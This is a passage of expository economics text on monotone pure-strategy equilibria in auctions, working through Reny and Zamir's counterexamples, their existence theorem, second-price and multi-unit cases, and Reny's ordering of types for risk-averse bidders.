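The bidder with the lowest possible signal bids v at that signal. Suppose a tract is worth the sum of two companies' signals, which are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then v(x, x) = 2x, F = x and f = 1, so the solution is b(x) = x. A company with a signal of 0.6 expects the tract to be worth 1.1 before it knows whether it has won. If it wins, the other signal must be below 0.6, which lowers the expected value to 0.9. The company bids 0.6, so its average profit when it wins is 0.3.

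### Why the argument fails with three unlike bidders

If the rivals use different bidding rules, no single signal determines whether a bid wins. A bidder's own signal may also be more informative about one rival than about another. Reny and Zamir (2004) show in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions* that Athey's single crossing condition for games can then fail, even though the signals are affiliated.

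The condition still holds if the signals are independent, or if values are purely private or purely common. With independent signals, a higher signal leaves beliefs about the rivals unchanged and doesn't reduce the gain from a higher bid in any state. If the object has the same unknown value V for everyone, and the signals are independent given V, we can treat V as the state. The gain from a higher bid then changes sign only once as V rises.

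Both of Reny and Zamir's counterexamples use the same three signals, each between 0 and 1. We call a signal high if it is above ½ and low otherwise. The signals of bidders 1 and 2 are independent and uniformly distributed. If bidder 1's signal is low, bidder 3's is also uniform. If bidder 1's signal is high, bidder 3's is twice as likely to be high as low, and is uniform within each half. Given bidder 1's signal, the rivals' signals have the following probabilities.

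| Rivals' signals | Both low | Only bidder 3's high | Only bidder 2's high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If bidder 1's signal is low | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| If bidder 1's signal is high | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

A high signal for bidder 1 is therefore informative about bidder 3 but not about bidder 2. In both examples, the object's value to bidder 1 depends mainly or entirely on bidder 2's signal.

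### Bids that lose money

In the first example, bidders 2 and 3 each follow an increasing rule, bidding 5 at a signal of ½ and 6 at a signal of 1. Bidder 1 always wins with a bid of 6, but wins with a bid of 5 only when both rivals' signals are low.

| Rivals' signals | Both low | Only bidder 3's high | Only bidder 2's high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to bidder 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
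| Profit from bidding 5 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit from bidding 6 | −5 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| Gain from the higher bid | −1 | −4 | 2 | 3 |

After a low signal, a bid of 5 earns −4/4 = −1 on average, and a bid of 6 earns (−5 − 4 + 2 + 3)/4 = −1. After a high signal, a bid of 5 earns −4/6 = −2/3, and a bid of 6 earns

−5/6 − 4/3 + 2/6 + 3/3 = −5/6.

Bidder 1 is indifferent between the two bids after a low signal and strictly prefers the lower one after a high signal. This violates single crossing. (The values here don't depend on bidder 1's own signal, but Reny and Zamir note that adding a small multiple of it would not remove the failure.)

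The violation arises because bidder 1 wins with a bid of 5 and loses 4 when both rivals' signals are low. A bid of 6 would lose 5. If bidder 3's signal becomes high, bidder 3 outbids 5 and bidder 1 avoids the loss, but a bid of 6 still wins an object worth only 2, for a loss of 4. The disadvantage of bidding 6 instead of 5 therefore grows from 1 to 4.

The example also violates one of the conditions in Quah and Strulovici's theorem for several rivals. As bidder 3's signal rises, the loss when bidder 2's signal is low grows from 1 to 4, while the gain when it is high grows only from 2 to 3. The ratio of loss to gain rises from 1/2 to 4/3, and a high signal for bidder 1 gives more weight to the states where this ratio is higher.

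Neither bid is sensible here, since bidder 1 could stay out and earn nothing.

### Bids that tie

The second example uses bids that do not lose money. Bidders 2 and 3 now bid 0 after a low signal and 120 after a high one. Bidder 1 can bid 0, 120 or 167, and tied bidders have an equal chance of winning.

| Rivals' signals | Both low | Only bidder 3's high | Only bidder 2's high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
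| Value to bidder 1 | 0 | 0 | 336 | 336 |
| Chance of winning with a bid of 120 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Expected profit from bidding 120 | −120 | −60 | 108 | 72 |
| Profit from bidding 167 | −167 | −167 | 169 | 169 |

A bid of 0 earns nothing. A bid of 167 earns 1 on average after either signal, because bidder 1's signal contains no information about bidder 2's. A bid of 120 earns (−120 − 60 + 108 + 72)/4 = 0 after a low signal, and after a high signal it earns

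−120/6 − 60/3 + 108/6 + 72/3 = 2.

Bidder 1's best bid therefore falls from 167 to 120 as its signal rises.

When bidder 3 also bids 120, bidder 1's chance of winning falls from 1 to 1/2 if the object is worthless, but only from 1/2 to 1/3 if it is valuable. Bidding 120 therefore earns bidder 1 an average of −6 if bidder 3's signal is low and 6 if it is high. Bidder 3's signal is more likely to be high when bidder 1's is high.

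Reny and Zamir show that single crossing can fail in such auctions in only these two ways. They add that, for bids that don't lose money, only ties at the lower of the two bids can make it fail.

### A condition that excludes both failures

Reny and Zamir therefore require single crossing only for certain comparisons. Suppose the rivals use monotone strategies, and compare two bids that have no chance of tying for the win, one of which has an expected payoff that is at least zero and at least as high as the other's. If that bid is the higher of the two, it must remain at least as good as the other when the bidder's signal rises, and if it is the lower, it must remain so when the signal falls.

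To prove that first-price auctions satisfy this condition, they assume that the signals are affiliated and have a positive joint density. They also assume that a bidder's payoff from winning never falls when a rival's signal rises, and strictly rises when the bidder's own signal rises. Finally, they assume that the payoff from winning with a higher bid, minus the payoff from winning with a lower one, never falls as the signals rise. This last assumption holds if bidders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, pay their own bids when they win, and place a value on the object that never falls when any signal rises.

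The proof builds on a result of Milgrom and Weber. If signals are affiliated and a function h is nondecreasing in each signal, then the expected value of h, given that each signal lies in some interval, never falls when the endpoints of the intervals rise. In the oil example, for instance, company 1 with a low signal expects the tract to be worth 3 if a bid of 2 wins and 4.125 if a bid of 4 wins, because winning with the higher bid does not rule out a middling signal for company 2. With a high signal, company 1 expects the tract to be worth 4.8 if a bid of 4 wins.

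Suppose a risk-neutral bidder 1 compares two bids b < b̄. We can again ignore the cases in which both bids lose. The remaining cases fall into four cells, according to whether each of the two rivals bids below b or between b and b̄. In the lowest cell, where both rivals bid below b, both of bidder 1's bids win, so the gain from the higher bid is −(b̄ − b). In the other three cells, only the higher bid wins, so the gain is w − b̄.

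If this gain never fell as the rivals' signals rose, Milgrom and Weber's result would imply that its average never falls as bidder 1's signal rises. But the gain can drop at the edge of the lowest cell, as it did from −1 to −4 in the first counterexample. Reny and Zamir extend the result to allow such drops, provided the gain never falls within a cell and its average is at least as high in a higher cell as in a lower one. These averages need to be calculated at only one of the two signals being compared.

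To prove the extension, let x < x′ be two signals for bidder 1, and let G(C, x) be the average gain in cell C given x. If the cell averages at x′ are in the right order, then

Σ Pr(C | x) G(C, x) ≤ Σ Pr(C | x) G(C, x′) ≤ Σ Pr(C | x′) G(C, x′).

The first inequality follows from Milgrom and Weber's result applied within each cell. The second follows from the same result applied to the function that replaces the gain in each cell with its average at x′. That function never falls as the rivals' signals rise, even if the original gain does.

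We still have to check the order of the cell averages. Suppose the lower bid b does not lose money on average at x′. Then the average value of the object in the lowest cell is at least b. By Milgrom and Weber's result, the average value in every other cell is at least as high, so the average gain in each of those cells is at least b − b̄, the gain in the lowest cell. By the same result, the average gains in the other cells are also in order.

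If b loses money at x′, a higher bid that earned at least zero at x is better than b, because it still earns at least zero at x′.

If the object in the first counterexample were worth at least 5 when both rivals' signals are low, it would be worth at least 5 in every other cell too. A bid of 5 would then never lose money, and the gain from bidding 6 would be at least −1 in every cell.

### From the weaker condition to an equilibrium

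Athey's existence proof uses single crossing only to show that sets of best replies rise in the strong set order. If bidders can stay out of the auction, their best replies never lose money, so the first kind of failure does not matter. To prevent the second kind, Reny and Zamir begin with auctions in which each bidder has a finite list of possible bids and no bid is on two lists. For example, one bidder might choose from 10, 20 and 30, another from 11, 21 and 31, and the third from 12, 22 and 32. Bidders then cannot tie for the win, and Athey's argument with jump points and Kakutani's theorem gives a monotone equilibrium.

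They then add more and more possible bids to each list and take the limit of the equilibria, as Athey did for prices. In the auctions with finite lists, they also require a small fraction of each bidder's types, those with the lowest signals, to stay out, so that any bid has some chance of winning. This fraction shrinks to zero in the limit. Bids that differ on every list can converge to the same number, so ties may reappear in the limit, and the proof has to rule them out.

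With private values, a bidder who would profit from winning a tie should bid slightly more and win for certain. With interdependent values, the higher bid could also win more often when the object is worth little, but Reny and Zamir show that raising the bid is still right if all tied bidders have an equal chance. The chance of winning a tie is lowest when many rivals tie, which tends to happen when signals are high and the object is valuable. A slightly higher bid therefore adds most to the chance of winning when the object is worth most. In the second counterexample, a bid of 121 would earn 168 − 121 = 47 after either signal, compared with 0 or 2 from bidding 120.

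Other rules for breaking ties can reverse this conclusion. Suppose two bidders have independent signals, uniform between 0 and 1, and each values the object at the other's signal. Both always bid ½, and the tie goes to the one who values the object more. A bidder with a signal of ½ then wins only when the object is worth more than ½, and earns 1/8 on average. By bidding slightly more, this bidder would always win but earn about zero on average.

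Such a rule cannot arise in the limit in Reny and Zamir's proof. In each auction with finite lists, a bidder never becomes more likely to win when a rival's signal rises, and the same holds in the limit. A bidder who sometimes lost a tie would therefore gain by bidding slightly more. In equilibrium, every tied bidder would have to win for certain, which is impossible, so ties have probability zero.

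The theorem covers any number of bidders, who may have different reserve prices and attitudes to risk. It also covers auctions that favour some bidders, for instance by counting a local firm's bid as 10% higher than it is. Economists had often studied unlike bidders through the first-order conditions for a best bid. Reny and Zamir point out that this analysis is empty if there is no equilibrium, and their theorem proves that one exists.

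The existence of a monotone equilibrium does not imply that every equilibrium is monotone. For independent signals, *Equilibrium in Sealed High Bid Auctions* (Maskin and Riley, 2000) shows that equilibrium bidding must be monotone under mild assumptions. For affiliated signals, *Monotonicity in asymmetric first-price auctions with affiliation* (McAdams, 2007) shows that if a "priority rule" breaks ties, every equilibrium has the same outcome as a monotone one, even if bidders randomise. If a coin flip breaks ties, other equilibria can exist. *Uniqueness in symmetric first-price auctions with affiliation* (McAdams, 2007) shows that there is only one monotone equilibrium when bidders are symmetric and risk-averse.

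### Signals with two components

Reny and Zamir's theorem assumes that each bidder's signal is a single number. They give an example with private values to suggest that the theorem fails without this assumption.

Bidder 1 observes X and Y, which are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and values the object at 6X. Bidders 2 and 3 both observe Y and Z, where Z is independent of X and Y and uniform on the union of the intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3]. Both value the object at 7 if Y = 1 and Z is at least 2, and at Z otherwise. Bidder 1 might know Y because it has spied on bidder 2.

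Since bidders 2 and 3 know that they have the same value, competition between them leads both to bid that value. Suppose X = 1, so bidder 1 values the object at 6.

| Bidder 1's expected profit | Bid of 1 | Bid of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 0, rivals bid between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Y = 1, rivals bid between 0 and 1 or bid 7 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Bidder 1's best bid is 3 if Y = 0 and 1 if Y = 1. Its bid therefore falls when one component of its signal rises and the other stays the same. Reny and Zamir show that the auction has no other equilibrium outcome.

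A rise in Y moves the rivals' bids that were between 2 and 3 to 7 and does not change their low bids. Like the news that led an investor to invest less, this is a first-order shift but not a likelihood ratio shift. It occurs even though Y and Z are independent and the rivals' value is nondecreasing in both. When signals have several components, an increasing function of affiliated variables need not be affiliated with them.

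The example doesn't strictly satisfy the theorem's other assumptions, because some signals are discrete and some are identical. Reny and Zamir conjecture that nearby examples with smooth distributions have no monotone equilibrium either.

### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Milgrom and Weber show that symmetric bidders have a monotone equilibrium in which a bidder with signal x bids v(x, x). Reny and Zamir show that monotonicity can fail with three unlike bidders, even if each signal is a single number.

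In their example, bidder 1's signal is 1 or 2 and bidder 3's is 0 or 3, and these two signals are always both low or both high. Bidder 2's signal is independent of them and is 0 with a probability between 2/3 and 1, say 0.8, and otherwise 4. Bidder 1 values the object at the sum of bidder 1's and bidder 2's signals. Bidders 2 and 3 each value it at their own signal, and bidding that value is their only undominated strategy.

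| Bidder 1's profit from winning | Bidder 2's signal is 0 | Bidder 2's signal is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's signal is 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Bidder 1's signal is 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

After a signal of 1, bidder 1 profits from winning in either case, so it bids above 4. After a signal of 2, winning in both cases earns 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4 on average. A bid between 3 and 4 is worse because it wins only in the bad case. Bidder 1 therefore bids below 3 and loses.

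The higher signal makes the object worth 1 more to bidder 1, but it also means bidder 3 bids 3 instead of 0, which raises the price when bidder 2's signal is low. In a first-price auction, a rival's bid affects whether a bidder wins but not what the winner pays. Reny and Zamir's theorem depends on this, although the payment can be some other function of the winner's own bid. The theorem would also be uninformative about second-price auctions without the restriction to undominated strategies, because there is often a trivial equilibrium in which one bidder always bids very high and the others stay out.

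### Several units for sale

When a seller offers several identical units, each bidder submits a list of bids, one for each unit. Actions and types are then lists of numbers. McAdams (2003), in *Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information*, extends Athey's theorem to games of this kind, with types that have no atoms and finitely many actions that form a lattice. Whenever the other players use monotone strategies, a player's interim payoff must satisfy two conditions:

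1. It has single crossing differences in the player's own action and type.
2. It is quasi-supermodular in the player's own action.

These are the two conditions in Milgrom and Shannon's theorem, applied to the interim payoff. McAdams shows that both hold if payoffs are supermodular or log-supermodular and types are affiliated. If types are independent, both hold if the payoff at every combination of types is supermodular in the player's own action and has increasing differences in that action and the types.

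McAdams uses the theorem to give the first proof that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists in a uniform-price auction where bidders want several units, values are not private and types are independent. In this auction, the highest bids win, and every winner pays the highest losing bid for each unit.

### Contractible sets of best replies

Like Athey, McAdams devotes much of the proof to showing that sets of monotone best replies are convex. Reny's *On the Existence of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* avoids this step with a fixed point theorem by Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery, which only requires the sets to be contractible, a property that is much easier to prove.

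Any monotone best reply can be combined with the largest one by having types below a cut-off follow the first strategy and types above it follow the largest. Every type still takes an optimal action, so the combined strategy is also a best reply. It is monotone because the strategy used by the higher types is nowhere below the other. Moving the cut-off from the highest type down to the lowest turns the first strategy into the largest one, and the change is continuous if no single type has positive probability. Doing this to every monotone best reply at once shrinks the set of monotone best replies to a single point, the largest one.

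A simple example shows why requiring convexity can be too restrictive. Suppose a player can choose (1, 0), (½, ½), (0, 1) or (1, 1). No two of the first three actions are comparable, so a monotone strategy uses at most one of them, for types below some cut-off, and (1, 1) above it. As the cut-off moves down to the lowest type, all these strategies approach the one that always takes (1, 1). The set of strategies therefore looks like three line segments joined at one end. It isn't convex, but we can shrink it along the segments to the point where they meet.

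Single crossing plays no part in this argument. Reny needs it, or something weaker, only to ensure that monotone best replies exist. The theorem requires that when the others use monotone strategies, each player has a monotone best reply, and that taking the higher of two such replies at every type gives another best reply. (If two actions are not comparable, "the higher" means their least upper bound.)

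One way to guarantee this is to assume weaker versions of McAdams's two conditions, which preserve only weak preferences. An even weaker assumption is enough, namely that if action a is optimal for some type and a′ is optimal for a higher type, then a ∨ a′ is also optimal for the higher type. The strong set order would also require a ∧ a′ to be optimal for the lower type. Reny's theorem also covers the auctions with separate lists of bids in Reny and Zamir's proof, where monotone best replies exist although single crossing can fail.

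### Choosing an order for risk-averse bidders

Reny's theorem also lets economists choose what counts as a higher type. This helps in uniform-price auctions, where McAdams (2007), in *On the failure of monotonicity in uniform-price auctions*, found that a bidder with strictly higher values for every unit may bid strictly less on some of them.

Risk aversion can have this effect. Suppose two units are for sale and a single rival is equally likely to bid (4, 4) or (4, 1). A bidder bids high for a first unit and must decide whether to bid above 4 for a second. Doing so wins both units at a price of 4 each, while a second bid below 1 wins only one unit, at a price of 4 or 1.

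| Bidder's profit | Rival bids 4 and 4 | Rival bids 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Values 6 and 5.2, low second bid | 2 | 5 |
| Values 6 and 5.2, high second bid | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Values 8 and 5.25, low second bid | 4 | 7 |
| Values 8 and 5.25, high second bid | 5.25 | 5.25 |

The low second bid is a gamble, and the high one gives a certain profit. If utility is the logarithm of profit, the bidder with values of 6 and 5.2 prefers the certain profit, which has an expected utility of 1.163 against 1.151 for the gamble. The bidder with values of 8 and 5.25 prefers the gamble, by 1.666 to 1.658. This bidder values each unit more than the first bidder does but bids less for the second unit. The higher value for the first unit makes this bidder richer and so more willing to take a risk, like the firm that received a lump sum.

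Reny therefore ranks types differently. Let M and μ be the highest and lowest marginal utilities over the possible range of profits. With two units, one type is higher than another if its value for the first unit is at least as high and its value for the second unit is higher by at least M/μ − 1 times the difference between their first-unit values. With logarithmic utility and profits between 2 and 7, M/μ is 3.5, so the second value must rise at least 2.5 times as much as the first. The two bidders in the table are not comparable in this order.

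To see why it works, suppose the first value rises by d and the second by e. The profit from winning two units rises by d + e, which adds at least μ(d + e) to utility. The profit from winning one unit rises by d, which adds at most Md. If e is at least (M/μ − 1)d, utility from winning two units rises at least as much as utility from winning one, so winning the second unit becomes no less attractive. For a risk-neutral bidder, M/μ = 1, and the order is the usual one.

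With this order, Reny proves that a uniform-price auction with risk-averse bidders and independent types has a monotone equilibrium. Values may depend on the other bidders' types if bids come from a finite list, but the proof requires private values if bidders can choose any nonnegative bids. The theorem also excludes trivial equilibria in which one bidder bids very high on every unit and the others bid zero. Monotonicity is less informative here than in the single-unit case, because it gives no prediction for types that the new order does not rank.

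Reny also treats discriminatory auctions, in which winners pay their own bids. Here a risk-averse bidder's payoff may not even be quasi-supermodular in the bids. Raising the bid for the first unit reduces the profit on it, which makes any profit on a second unit more valuable. If the second bid rises to the second unit's value, that unit brings no profit, and this reason for a high first bid disappears. The best first bid can therefore fall when the second rises. But with private values and constant absolute risk aversion, the weaker assumption about a ∨ a′ still holds under the new order, and a monotone equilibrium exists.

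Another application is price competition between firms that each know their own cost and have some information about demand, which may be good news for some firms and bad news for others. A higher cost always makes a higher price more attractive, but the information about demand can make it more or less attractive. Reny counts one type as higher than another only if its demand signal is at least as high and its cost is higher by enough to outweigh any effect of the difference in signals. If the firms fall into groups that sell substitutes, with affiliated costs within each group and independent costs across groups, there is a pure-strategy equilibrium in which a firm's price never falls as its cost rises, though it may rise or fall with the demand signal.
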